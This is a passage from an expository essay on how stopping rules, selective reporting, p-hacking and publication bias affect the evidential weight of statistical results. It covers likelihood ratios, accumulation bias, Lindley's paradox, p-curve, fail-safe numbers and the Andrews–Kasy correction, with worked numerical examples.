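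Fletcher is right that anyone who accepts the principle has to say that an experiment's reliability matters while it is being planned but stops mattering once the data are in. Many scientists don't believe that. Fletcher points out that psychologists worried about replication treat undisclosed optional stopping as a fault, whatever kind of statistics the researcher used.

### When the reason for stopping is itself evidence

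The principle applies only to stopping rules that Fletcher calls noninformative. A rule is noninformative if, given the data so far, the probability of stopping does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true, and if learning which rule the researcher chose gives no further information about the hypothesis.

Edwards, Lindman and Savage gave an example in which the first condition fails. An observer sets out to count the lions that drink at a watering hole, but lions chase him away before he has seen any drink. His count is zero, but his reason for stopping shows that there are plenty of lions. Similarly, if a medical trial stops because patients refuse to come back, that may reveal something about side effects that the number of cures does not.

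A stopping rule can also break the second condition. A researcher experienced with a drug may plan an unusually long trial because she suspects its effect is tiny. A reader who trusts her judgement then learns something about the effect from the plan itself. Some defenders of the principle have suggested that such cases explain why people feel stopping rules matter. Fletcher answers that the principle was never about such cases, so they can't be used to defend it.

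A stopping rule can also matter when the reader's calculation leaves out something that affected the decision to stop. In *We continuously increased the number of animals until statistical significance was reached*, Andrew Gelman discusses a biology paper that used those words to describe its method. He thinks the paper has serious problems, but he does not object to collecting data until they look good, as long as the model includes everything the decision depended on, especially time. If later patients tend to be healthier than earlier ones, a trial that goes on until the cure rate looks high will end after a run of healthy patients. A reader who assumes that all the patients were alike will then credit the treatment with the improvement.

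### Deciding to run another study

Researchers decide whether to run another study much as they decide whether to add patients, by looking at the results so far. They are more likely to run a second study if the first was promising. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) calls the resulting distortion *accumulation bias*. It would exist even if researchers published everything, because some studies are never run. Meta-analyses combine the results of several studies, so they usually cover only topics that have been studied several times, and those tend to be topics whose first studies did well.

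Ter Schure and Grünwald's main example is a model they call Gold Rush. If the first study of a treatment is significant in the hoped-for direction, someone always runs a second. A second study follows a non-significant result 10% of the time, and never follows a significant result in the wrong direction. Later studies follow the same pattern, except that a non-significant one leads to another only 2% of the time. They chose extreme numbers to make the effect easy to see.

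Suppose 100,000 treatments are useless. By chance, 2.5% of the first studies are significant in the right direction, and all of these lead to a second study. Another 95% are not significant, and a tenth of these also lead to a second study, so 12,000 treatments get one. The first studies of those 12,000 have an average z-score of 0.49, although the average over all 100,000 is zero. After the second study and each later one, only 4.4% of the useless treatments just tested get another, and the studies that led to another have an average z-score of 1.33. The table shows how this builds up. The last column is for 100,000 treatments that work, tested with 80% power.

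| Studies in the series | Useless treatments that get this far | Their average combined z-score | Share of them significant when combined | Working treatments that get this far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 5% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 0.34 | 10% | 82,000 |
| 3 | 528 | 1.05 | 23% | 66,000 |
| 4 | 23 | 1.57 | 40% | 53,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.00 | 53% | 43,000 |

When a series on a useless treatment has ten studies, the average combined z-score is 3.5, which would normally be very strong evidence that the treatment works. An ordinary meta-analysis of such a long series is badly misleading because its p-value is valid only if the number of studies didn't depend on their results.

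The last column is reassuring because it shows that long series of studies on useless treatments hardly ever happen in this model. About one working treatment in seven would get ten studies, compared with about one useless treatment in 600 billion.

The likelihood ratio needs no correction for the decision to run another study if that decision depends only on results the reader can see. Suppose three studies have z-scores of 2.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The first was significant, which made a second study certain. The second was not significant, which left a 2% chance of a third. Given those results, these probabilities are the same whether or not the treatment works, so the factor of 0.02 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The reader can therefore multiply the likelihood ratios of the three studies.

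Ter Schure and Grünwald explain the result as a series of bets. Someone starts with a dollar and bets against the null hypothesis on the outcome of each study, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. The amount they have at any point equals the likelihood ratio so far. After each study they can stop, or stake all their money on the next. If the null hypothesis is true, no rule for when to stop makes a profit on average. So anyone who ends with a lot of money has good evidence against the null hypothesis, whatever their reasons for stopping or continuing.

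If meta-analysts conclude that a treatment works only when the ratio reaches 20 to 1, they will wrongly conclude this about at most 5% of useless treatments, no matter who decided to run more studies or when. The rule is stricter than it sounds, since a single study with 80% power needs a p-value of about 0.007 to reach 20 to 1. But the 5% is a share of all useless treatments, including the great majority that never got past one study. Among the few that reach five or ten studies, the error rate can be much higher. A meta-analyst who looks only at long series therefore needs to combine the ratio with the prior odds, using Bayes' rule.

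To correct the p-value for accumulation bias, researchers would need to know the probability of each decision to continue the research or do a meta-analysis, and nobody knows these probabilities. Ignoring earlier results isn't a practical way to avoid the bias, because it would waste money and expose patients to needless trials. Campaigners against research waste ask scientists to check the existing evidence before starting a new study, but following this advice adds to the bias.

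Accumulation bias affects which studies are run, whereas publication bias affects which results are reported. Once someone has decided to run a third study, its result is as likely to be high or low as that of any other study of the treatment. That no longer holds if the third study was published because its result was significant.

### Picking the best of ten

A researcher can also look at all her results before deciding which one to analyse. Dawid claimed in 1994 that someone using Bayes' rule needs no correction for this. His claim relies on the same cancellation, because the choice depends only on data already in the calculation. Senn checked it by simulating his company's compounds in groups of ten. Each extra unit of measured effect went with 0.19 extra units of true effect for compounds taken at random and 0.20 for the compound with the best measured effect in each group, so a given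 measured effect implied about the same true effect in both cases.

Many people find this hard to accept, and Dawid himself was uneasy about it. He blamed standard priors, which he thought had an "unreasonable determinism property". Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that if you say true effects follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, you claim to know as much as someone who has tested thousands of compounds on enormous samples, so the scores of nine other compounds add nothing.

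Researchers seldom know this much. The ten compounds may belong to one chemical family whose average effect is unknown, and then the other nine scores matter a good deal. Suppose one compound scores 3, the other nine average 1, and the measurement error has half the variance of the true effects. From its own score alone, the top compound's true effect would be estimated at 2. Senn's formula gives 1.14 if compounds in the same family are practically identical, 1.7 if families account for three quarters of the variation between compounds, and 2 again if they account for half.

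In most of these cases the estimate depends on the other nine scores, but it never depends on this compound being the best. A compound with the same score that ranked in the middle of its group would get the same estimate if the other nine scores had the same average. The reader still needs all ten scores and a believable view of how similar the compounds are. Dawid, commenting on Senn's article, warned that choosing what to analyse after seeing the data can make the conclusion far more sensitive to the prior.

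Senn then changes one detail, so that a researcher takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the sample with the highest average. Now even Bayesians have to correct for the selection. If the treatment does nothing, the reported sample will have a p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

### What the reader does not see

The ten compounds and the ten samples differ in which data the reader doesn't see. Once the prior is settled, a researcher's choice cancels out of the likelihood ratio if it depends only on data the reader sees, but not if it depends on hidden data about the same effect. Jaynes's second researcher looked at his results five times, but every patient he looked at is among the 100 he reported, so his decision to stop cancels out.

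Suppose he had worked in separate batches of 100 instead, starting again with new patients until a batch had at least 70 cures, and published only that batch. His paper could read exactly like the first researcher's, with 100 patients and 70 cures. A treatment with a 60% cure rate passes in 2.5% of batches and one with a 70% rate passes in 55%, but either would eventually produce a publishable batch. The reader therefore has to multiply the likelihood ratio of 8.7 to 1 for the 70% rate by 0.025 and divide by 0.55, which leaves 0.39 to 1, so the same 70 cures now favour the 60% rate.

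If he reports the discarded batches, the problem disappears, and readers don't need to know why he started again. If there were two, with 61 and 58 cures, adding them in gives 189 cures in 300 patients, and odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the 60% rate.

He might also run only one trial and say nothing if it fails. This does not weaken a success he reports, just as it did not for the 1,000 drugs that researchers tested once each. In his trial, 70 cures still give 8.7 to 1, because his decision to publish depended only on the 100 patients whose results the reader has.

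His silence does harm when other people are testing the same treatment. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines 19 other researchers who failed and never published, and whose existence nobody suspects. Three would be enough to stop the published success from favouring the higher cure rate. Each team that runs the same trial and stays silent has had fewer than 70 cures, which happens 45% of the time if the cure rate is 70% and 98% of the time if it is 60%. One silent team therefore cuts the odds from 8.7 to 4.0, two cut them to 1.9, and three cut them to 0.86.

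## Is a p-value just under 0.05 worse than one just over it?

Suppose one researcher reports a single trial of a drug with a p-value of 0.06, and another reports a single trial of a similar drug with a p-value of 0.049. By the usual 0.05 threshold, the first trial failed and the second succeeded, although the results are almost the same. With one-sided tests and 80% power, as before, the z-scores are 1.55 and 1.65, and the likelihood ratios are 2.2 to 1 and 2.8 to 1 in favour of the drug. A reader who started at even odds should put the probability that the drug works at 68% after the first trial and 74% after the second.

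That comparison assumes that both researchers would have shown whatever they found. If the second one repeated the trial until it was significant and hid the failures, the reader has to divide 2.8 by 16, which leaves nearly 6 to 1 against the drug. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of this gets:

likelihood ratio for 0.049 = 2.78 × (0.90 + 0.10/0.80) / (0.90 + 0.10/0.05) = 0.98

The p-value of 0.049 then provides no evidence. The p-value of 0.06 still provides 2.2-to-1 evidence, because a researcher of this kind would never have reported it. A 1.5% chance that the researcher is of this kind is enough to make the two results equally strong evidence.

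### Lindley's paradox

Some readers distrust a p-value of 0.049 for a reason unrelated to hidden studies. When a study has very high power, a real effect would almost always give a p-value far below 0.05, so a value that barely passes is more likely if there is no effect. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) gives the general form. If the sample grows while the z-score, and so the p-value, stays the same, the likelihood ratio favours the null hypothesis more and more, without limit, for almost any prior view of how large the effect might be.

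If we use the default bell curve for effect sizes from the optional-stopping examples, data with a two-sided p-value of exactly 0.05 favour no effect by 1.5 to 1 at 100 observations, 15 to 1 at 10,000, and almost 150 to 1 at a million. The p-value fixes the measured average at about two standard errors from zero, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. At a million observations the average is only 0.002, so close to zero that it is far more probable under the null hypothesis than under the bell curve. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that statisticians still disagree about how much the paradox matters and how to resolve it.

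The paradox also appears with a single assumed effect size. In a blog post, Lakens (2015) calculates that a study with 50% power has a 3.8% chance of producing a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, against 1% if there is no effect. At 95% power the chance is 1.1%, so a p-value in that range hardly distinguishes an effect from no effect, and above 96% power it favours no effect. That much power is realistic, since a study with 580 people in each group has 96% power to detect a difference between group means of 0.2 standard deviations.

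The next table extends the calculation for the two trials to other levels of power, again with one-sided tests.

| Power | 0.06 | 0.049, full reporting | 0.049, 10% chance that the researcher is selective | Suspicion above which 0.06 is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 2.6% |

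When a trial has high power, a p-value of 0.049 is evidence against the drug, but 0.06 is even stronger evidence against it. A value just under the threshold can therefore be worse than one just over it only because of selective reporting, not because of Lindley's paradox.

Results near the threshold are weak evidence even at the power most favorable to them. The 3.9 in the top row is about the highest value that any assumed effect size can give for a one-sided p-value of 0.049. In *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XI*, on their blog Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau repeat a challenge to find any published result with a p-value of 0.049 that gives compelling and plausible evidence against the null hypothesis.

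Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalyzes an experiment in which Yanai and Lercher gave 33 students a data set whose points formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Fourteen of the 19 students told to test specific hypotheses missed the gorilla, compared with five of the 14 given none (p = 0.034). Wagenmakers and Gronau calculate a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1 in favor of an effect if it could only go in the predicted direction, and 3 to 1 if it could go either way. They could get a ratio above 10 only by choosing a prior to fit the result.

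### What one p-value can show about a researcher

Some readers circle p-values just under 0.05 as a sign that something is wrong. Huhn (2025), in *I don't think Lindley's paradox supports p-circling*, objects to the habit whether the reader's reason is p-hacking or the paradox. (P-hacking means trying several analyses or samples until the p-value falls below the threshold.)

Huhn simulated p-hacking in 100,000 experiments with no real effect and 100 people in each of two groups. Whenever the result was not significant, the simulated researcher added 20 people to each group and tested again. This produced a small bump in p-values just below 0.05, but more of the extra false positives had p-values below 0.04 than between 0.04 and 0.05. A significance threshold of about 0.038 would have brought the false positive rate back to 5%. Huhn concludes that a single p-value can't tell us much about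 malpractice.

The calculation with the 10% suspicion mostly supports this. For a reader who starts at even odds on the drug, seeing 0.049 raises the probability that the researcher repeats trials and hides failures from 10% to 41%, but seeing 0.03 would raise it to 33%. Most of the suspicion comes from the result being significant at all, so it would be odd to distrust 0.049 but accept 0.03 without question. Even at 41%, the researcher is more likely to be honest than not.

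Huhn objects that the argument from Lindley's paradox assumes a particular effect size, so a critic who says a p-value would be rare at 97% power must explain why the effect should be that large. This seems right for most of the p-values that people casually circle as suspicious, since few of those studies have such power. The objection is weaker when researchers chose their sample size to have that much power to detect an effect of 0.2 and then get a p-value of 0.045. They specified the effect size themselves, and it explains their result no better than chance does.

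### P-curve

A collection of p-values can show more than a single one. In *P-Curve*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) proposed looking at the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies, which they call a *p-curve*. They leave out the non-significant results because nobody knows how many are missing.

If none of the effects is real, the curve of significant p-values is flat, with as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. If the effects are real, smaller values are more common. When a researcher repeats a study until it is significant and shows only that result, the likelihood ratio in favor of a real effect is the height of the curve at the reported p-value divided by the height of the flat line. At 80% power, this ratio is 6.2 for p = 0.001, 0.92 for p = 0.01 and 0.17 for p = 0.049. Simonsohn and colleagues calculate that studies with 46% power give about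 six p-values below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05, and studies with 79% power give about 18.

P-hacking can make significant p-values pile up just under 0.05, because someone who adds participants until the result is significant will usually stop soon after p falls below that threshold.

The 2014 method tests whether small p-values are more common than chance would explain. It divides each significant p-value by 0.05, which gives results spread evenly between 0 and 1 if no effect is real. It then combines them with Fisher's method, which adds up their natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 become 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, and the total is 14.7. Three studies of nonexistent effects would reach a total that high only about 2% of the time. Simonsohn and colleagues say that such a set has "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting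 can't be the whole explanation.

The three p-values of 0.01 in row B give a total of 9.7. Three studies of a useless drug would reach that total 14% of the time, so the test is inconclusive. The evidence from row B was similarly inconclusive, at 0.8 to 1, when the researcher was known to hide failures.

If the test finds nothing, a follow-up checks whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce. P-values of 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049 give a flatter curve (p = 0.003), so Simonsohn and colleagues would say that this set lacks evidential value. They also tried the method on 20 experiments from a leading social psychology journal whose researchers reported only results adjusted for another variable. Simonsohn's team suspected that many of these researchers had adjusted because the simpler analysis failed. The p-values from these experiments were concentrated towards 0.05,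 while those from 20 experiments with no such signs were concentrated towards zero.

The method works only if the p-values are independent of each other, test the hypothesis each study was about, and would be evenly spread if there were no effect. It also assumes that p-hackers stop once they get a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who instead runs ten independent tests of a useless drug and reports the smallest p-value will get values near 0.01 about 1.4 times as often as values near 0.049, so a large enough collection of such results would look like evidence of a real effect. And a positive result means only that at least one of the effects is real, since a few strong studies can hide many false ones.

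The result of a p-curve analysis also depends on which studies it includes. One analysis of 34 studies on "power posing" (the idea that an expansive posture makes people bolder) found the evidence lacking. Defenders of the idea then analysed 55 studies, including the original 34, and found clear evidential value.

### The dispute over p-curve

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) recount that case in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, then criticize the mathematics of p-curve, mainly the 2015 version, which replaced the logarithms with z-scores. Suppose three studies have z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. Their combined p-value is 0.048, so the set passes the test. Rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198, and the set fails. The rounding only moves the third study's p-value from 0.0495 to 0.049996, but the 2015 method penalizes values that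 close to 0.05 very heavily. The same rounding changes an ordinary likelihood ratio at 80% power by about 1%.

They also point out that the 2015 method ignores a study with a p-value just above 0.05, but one just below can cancel all the others. They object that the lower p-value can't be weaker evidence, because p-hacking can't remove evidence from the original data. That is true for someone who has the data, but the lower p-value can be weaker evidence for a reader who has only the report, as the comparison of 0.06 and 0.049 shows. This doesn't justify the 2015 method, though, because its penalty depends on tiny distances from the threshold rather than on an estimate of how often researchers hide results.

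Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that the method has these properties but argues that they seldom matter. When he lowered every p-value in simulated sets of about ten studies by 0.001, the overall result got weaker instead of stronger in at most 2.8% of sets. Adding a study with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the method's chance of detecting real effects by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. A study with 35% power would produce a p-value that close to the threshold only about once in 2,500 times. His online tool also shows how the result changes when the highest p-values are removed, which would expose the problem.

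He prefers the 2015 version because one extreme result may come from an error or fraud. Five p-values of 0.01 pass that version (p = 0.03) but not Fisher's method (p = 0.097). One p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 pass Fisher's method (p = 0.012) but not the 2015 version (p = 0.68). For someone worried about selective reporting, the five moderate results seem the better set.

P-curve's estimate of average power is harder to defend. Morey and Davis-Stober construct a case in which effects vary widely and the true average is 66%, but the estimate is 87% however many studies go into it. Simonsohn replies that a few studies with extremely high power cause the error, and that the estimate is accurate in more ordinary mixtures. *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, accuses both sides of choosing simulations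 that suit them. Schimmack prefers to test the method on real data. In a large project that repeated published psychology studies, the p-values of the original studies gave an estimate of 91%, but only 36% of the repeats succeeded (Replication Index, *Is z-curve just another p-curve*, 2026). Schimmack recommends his own method, z-curve, which allows power to vary between studies. Erik (2026), in *Concerns about the z-curve method*, suspects that it has similar problems.

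In a blog post, Gelman (2025) agrees with Morey and Davis-Stober's statistical argument but still finds p-curve useful for picturing what selection does. He wouldn't use it as a formal test, or treat passing it as a sign that there are no problems. Morey also doesn't object to looking at a set of p-values, provided the reader is very humble about what to conclude.

### Fast and slow p-hacking

Whether p-hacking makes p-values pile up just below 0.05 depends on how much each new attempt changes the p-value. *p-hacking fast and slow* (Simonsohn, 2020) distinguishes two cases. In *slow p-hacking*, each attempt changes it only a little. A researcher with 25,000 observations and a p-value of 0.09 might drop 57 of them and try again. Because the changes are so small, her first significant p-value will be just below 0.05. In *fast p-hacking*, each attempt is nearly independent of the last, as when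 a researcher compares many pairs of treatments in one experiment. If there is no effect, the p-value then changes by 33 percentage points on average from one attempt to the next, and the first significant value can be anywhere below 0.05.

Simonsohn simulated fast and slow p-hacking, each with enough intensity to raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 30%. Only slow p-hacking produced a pile-up of p-values just below 0.05, although both made the results equally untrustworthy. So p-hacking may be common even in a field without a pile-up.

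The distinction also changes what a reader should make of a single result. Suppose that a slow p-hacker can rework any p-value up to 0.30 until it falls between 0.04 and 0.05, and that a fast p-hacker runs up to seven separate experiments and reports the first significant one. Each gets a significant result for a useless drug 30% of the time. At 80% power, the likelihood ratios are:

| Reported p-value | Honest researcher | Slow p-hacker | Fast p-hacker |
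| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 99 | 20 |

Slow p-hacking ruins only the results near the threshold, where all the reworked values end up, whereas fast p-hacking weakens every significant result by the same factor of about five. Being suspicious of a p-value of 0.049 therefore makes sense in fields where slow p-hacking is the main worry, which Simonsohn guesses are those that analyse messy observational data. A milder slow p-hacker, who can rework only values up to 0.10, brings the top row down to 1.9 to 1, slightly worse than the 2.2 to 1 from an openly reported 0.06.

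Editors may already be wary of results just under 0.05. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) found that results in papers newly submitted to a journal bunched around the significance threshold, before any editor had chosen among them. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without sending them to reviewers, but reviewers tended to favour significant results.

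### When p-hacking makes estimates more accurate

Slow p-hacking can even bring published estimates closer to the truth. Suppose a drug's true effect is one standard error, and journals publish only results with a z-score above 1.96. The published estimates will average about 2.5 standard errors, because only studies that overestimate the effect by chance are published. If researchers then push every result between 1.5 and 1.96 up to exactly 1.96, nearly twice as many studies are published, and the added ones have the smallest estimate that counts as significant. The published average falls to about 2.25, so the exaggeration shrinks by a sixth.

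In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) prove a general version. In their model, journals publish all significant results and a fraction of the rest. Researchers can draw a fresh estimate (fast p-hacking) or nudge their existing one over the significance threshold (slow p-hacking). Fast p-hacking always makes the published average more exaggerated. Slow p-hacking does too if journals publish most non-significant results, because it replaces smaller estimates that would have been published anyway with larger ones. If journals publish few non-significant results, slow p-hacking reduces the exaggeration, so banning only slow p-hacking could make the published average more exaggerated.

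Cai and colleagues estimated the model on two bodies of research. The first was 328 studies of nudges, which are changes to how people encounter a choice, such as making one option the default. Non-significant and negative results were about 8% as likely to be published as positive significant ones. The published effects averaged 0.53 standard deviations, while the estimated true average was 0.17. Without p-hacking, the published average would have been an estimated 0.96, so p-hacking may have removed as much as 54% of the bias. The second was research on whether development aid promotes economic growth. The published average was 0.185, compared with an estimated 0.121 without p-hacking and an estimated true average of −0.113, so p-hacking increased the bias by 27%. Cai and colleagues note that p-values in the nudge studies cluster at the threshold, as slow p-hacking would produce, while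 those in the aid studies do not.

These figures are rough, because they assume that true effects follow a bell curve and that each researcher draws at most one extra estimate, and the 0.96 has a standard error of 0.18. They also describe only averages. In the example with a true effect of one standard error, the published average improved because more studies passed the threshold. But if the drug did nothing, the same nudging would raise the share of studies that seem to show it works from 2.5% to 6.7%.

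## How many attempts lie behind a reported result?

Three teams that didn't report their results were enough to overturn the conclusion from the 70 cures, so a reader who suspects hidden failures needs some idea of how many there are. In the earlier example, a researcher repeats a study of one drug until three results are significant, then reports three p-values of 0.01. With 80% power, this takes 3.75 studies on average if the drug works and 60 if it does nothing. The third significant result comes within eight studies 99.9% of the time if the drug works and 0.6% of the time if it doesn't, so knowing the number of studies would nearly settle whether it works.

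### What the researcher could afford

The earlier figure of 0.8 to 1 for these three results assumed a researcher who could go on forever. Suppose instead that the money runs out after a fixed number of studies, and that the researcher publishes nothing if the third success hasn't come by then. The likelihood ratio is then:

0.79 × (chance of three successes within the budget if the drug works) / (the same chance if it is useless)

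| Most studies the researcher could afford | Chance of three successes, working drug | Chance of three successes, useless drug | Likelihood ratio for three p-values of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51% | 0.0125% | 3,200 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 1.2% | 68 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 7.5% | 10 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 88% | 0.9 |

The cost of a study therefore helps readers judge how many unreported attempts might lie behind its result. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology with 80% power takes 280 people in each of two groups, so 60 attempts would need 33,600 people, and it would be hard to recruit that many without anyone noticing. Sixty studies with 20 people in each group need only 2,400. Three significant results from large, expensive trials therefore deserve less suspicion than three from small, cheap ones, even apart from the difference in power.

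The relevant number of possible studies may also be the total for a whole field. If 20 laboratories can each run five studies of the same drug, and a reviewer collects the three successes that are published, the reviewer is in the same position as someone reading three successes reported by one researcher who could run 100 studies.

Readers usually have only a rough idea of how many studies someone could have run. Suppose a reader thinks that limits of 3, 10, 20 and 100 studies are equally likely. To weigh a report of three successes, the reader should average the chance of three successes across the four limits, separately for a working drug and a useless one, and then divide the first average by the second. That gives 2.9 to 1, whereas averaging the four likelihood ratios would wrongly give more than 800 to 1. A useless drug almost never produces three successes when the limit is small,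 so if the drug is useless, there is a 91% chance that the report came from someone who could run 100 studies. If the drug works, that chance is 28%.

The answer depends mostly on how much probability the reader assigns to the largest budget. Lowering that probability from 25% to 5%, and splitting the remaining 95% equally among the other three budgets, raises the ratio from 2.9 to about 9.

### When someone has kept count

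Many researchers now register their studies in advance, so a reader can sometimes count those whose results were never reported. In the likelihood Andrews and Kasy give for this case, each missing study contributes the probability that a study would go unpublished, given the true effect. If only non-significant results go missing, each missing study multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, just as a reported failure would. The factor stays the same if journals publish some non-significant results, as long as they choose them without regard to the size of the result.

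For a reader who began at even odds, the three p-values of 0.01 leave odds of 680 to 1 in favour of the drug if one study is missing, 30 to 1 if three are missing, and 1.3 to 1 if five are missing. If six are missing, the odds are 0.28 to 1, and the drug is more likely useless than not.

Studies can go unpublished without having failed, though. Before registries, ethics committees kept the best lists of studies that had started. *Bayesian Estimation of the Number of Unseen Studies in a Meta-Analysis* (Eberly and Casella, 1999) describes how Easterbrook and colleagues followed up 285 projects that an Oxford committee had approved between 1984 and 1987. Of the 78 that remained unpublished, 43 had null results. Researchers never wrote up 26 of those 43 because the results were null, and journals rejected only eight.

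If researchers abandon a fifth of all studies for reasons unrelated to the results, such as losing a grant, each missing study multiplies the odds in favour of the drug by 0.36/0.96, or 0.375. Five missing studies then leave odds of 24 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1, and it takes nine to turn the evidence against the drug.

Sometimes a lawsuit, a leak or an old archive reveals the missing results. The calculation then no longer needs the reporting rule, and the answer can differ greatly from the estimate based on the count. If the five hidden studies all had p-values of 0.10, the eight results together favour the drug by about 5,200 to 1. If all five had p-values of 0.50, the eight together count against it by about 1,600 to 1.

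When nobody has counted the attempts, Eberly and Casella estimate the total from the published studies. They treat it as the number of tries needed to get the observed number of publications, given some probability that any one study gets published. They put a prior on that probability, based on the share of studies that are significant and the share of non-significant studies that journals accept. The method is weak because they estimate the first share from the published studies alone. If all three of three published studies are significant, they estimate that all studies are significant, and hence that none are missing. A reader worried about hidden failures would instead take those three significant results as a sign that some studies are missing.

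### The fail-safe number

For decades, many meta-analysts calculated how many hidden studies it would take to overturn their conclusion, rather than estimating how many there were. Rosenthal (1979) proposed this calculation, which others came to call the *fail-safe number*, in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. The *file drawer* is the set of studies that researchers ran and never reported. Rosenthal's extreme case was a field whose journals contain the 5% of studies that succeeded by chance, while the other 95% go unreported.

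The fail-safe number is based on a common way of combining studies, which is to add their z-scores and divide by the square root of the number of studies. Hidden studies with an average z-score of zero leave the sum unchanged but increase the number of studies, so the combined z-score falls. The fail-safe number is how many such studies would lower the combined z-score to 1.645, where the result just stops being significant. The three p-values of 0.01 have z-scores that add up to 6.98. Dividing 6.98 by the square root of 18 gives 1.645, so the total is 18 studies. Three of those are the reported ones, which makes the fail-safe number 15.

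The mistake is to assume that the hidden studies' z-scores average zero. If a drug does nothing, the z-scores of all the studies average zero, but journals have published the highest ones. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, calculates that the 95% left unpublished average −0.11. This small difference reduces the number of hidden studies needed in this example from 15 to 10.

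In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour, and got a fail-safe number of 65,122. They thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies existed. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (Schonemann and Scargle, 2008) reproduces a reply by the psychologist Richard Darlington, in which about a tenth as many would be enough. If there were no effects and journals published only the 5% of studies that were significant by chance, 345 publications would require 6,900 studies in total. The 6,555 unpublished studies would have an average z-score of −0.11 and would exactly cancel the 345 published ones.

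Darlington's literature was imaginary, since many of the real 345 studies were not significant. The fail-safe number implies that their average z-score was about 1.2. If the hidden studies had an average z-score of −0.11, about 3,000 of them would have been enough to make the combined result non-significant. If they were mirror images of the published studies, as in Scargle's thought experiment, 345 would bring the total to zero. The number needed could therefore be 345 or 65,122, depending on what the hidden studies found, and the fail-safe formula assumes that their z-scores averaged zero. Even 3,000 is a lot of hidden studies, so Rosenthal and Rubin may still have been right about the effect.

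The fail-safe number also grows with the square of the number of published studies, while the real file drawer grows only in proportion to it. In Scargle's example, researchers run 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist and publish the 50 that reach significance by chance. By the formula, overturning the result would take about 78 hidden studies for each published one, but there are actually only 19. With three such published studies, the formula's number is too low instead, at about 11 hidden studies in all when the true number would be 57 on average.

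Correcting the average wouldn't completely repair the method, because the method checks only whether the combined result is significant. With six hidden failures averaging −0.11, the three p-values of 0.01 still give a combined z-score of 2.1 (p = 0.02). If the drug worked, nine studies with 80% power would be expected to give about 7.5. A score of 2.1 is much closer to what a useless drug would produce, which is why the likelihood ratio already favors the drug being useless when there are six hidden failures.

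Darlington sent his criticism to *Psychological Bulletin*, which had published Rosenthal's paper, in 1980, and the editor rejected it the following year. Hoben Thomas submitted much the same argument in 1985, and the journal rejected it in 1988, the year Iyengar and Greenhouse published the point elsewhere. Schonemann and Scargle present this history as itself an example of publication bias. They also calculate how large a file drawer can plausibly be. If there is no effect and journals publish every result significant at the 5% level, there can be at most 19 hidden studies for each published one. The maximum falls to 5.9 if journals also publish a tenth of the rest, whereas Rosenthal and Rubin's figure was 189.

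### Learning the reporting rule from the literature

A reader can try to estimate how often failures get published, rather than ask how many failures would overturn a result. Iyengar and Greenhouse tried plausible rules for how a study's result affects its chance of publication. Andrews and Kasy estimate the rule from data.

The first method uses replications. Suppose two teams run the same experiment with the same number of participants. Whatever the true effect is, the first team is as likely to get a significant result and the second a non-significant one as the reverse. Now suppose a journal publishes all of the first team's significant results but only one in ten of the others, while the second team publishes whatever it finds. Among published pairs, a significant original with a non-significant replication will then be ten times as common as the reverse. From this ratio, researchers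 can estimate how often non-significant results are published relative to significant ones, without knowing the true effects.

The second way needs only the published estimates and their standard errors. Small studies should give the same spread of results as large ones, plus extra noise, so gaps in the small studies' results show which results are missing. This works only if small and large studies investigate effects of similar size. That may be false if researchers run larger studies when they expect smaller effects.

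Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, all of which another team had repeated. From the replications, Andrews and Kasy estimated that non-significant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The estimate from the original papers alone was 3.8%. The standard 95% confidence interval included zero in two of the 18 original studies. After correction for selective publication, it included zero in 12, and the corrected estimates were fairly close to the replication results.

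At a publication rate of 2.9%, a reader with several published studies of the same drug would divide each likelihood ratio by 10.4 instead of 16 (using one-sided tests and 80% power, as before). Three p-values of 0.01 would then give a combined likelihood ratio of 2.9 to 1. The estimated rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. It may also be lower than journals' actual publication rate, because the replicators chose the most important significant finding from each paper. Andrews and Kasy acknowledge that their figure combines the chance of being published with the chance of being picked for replication.

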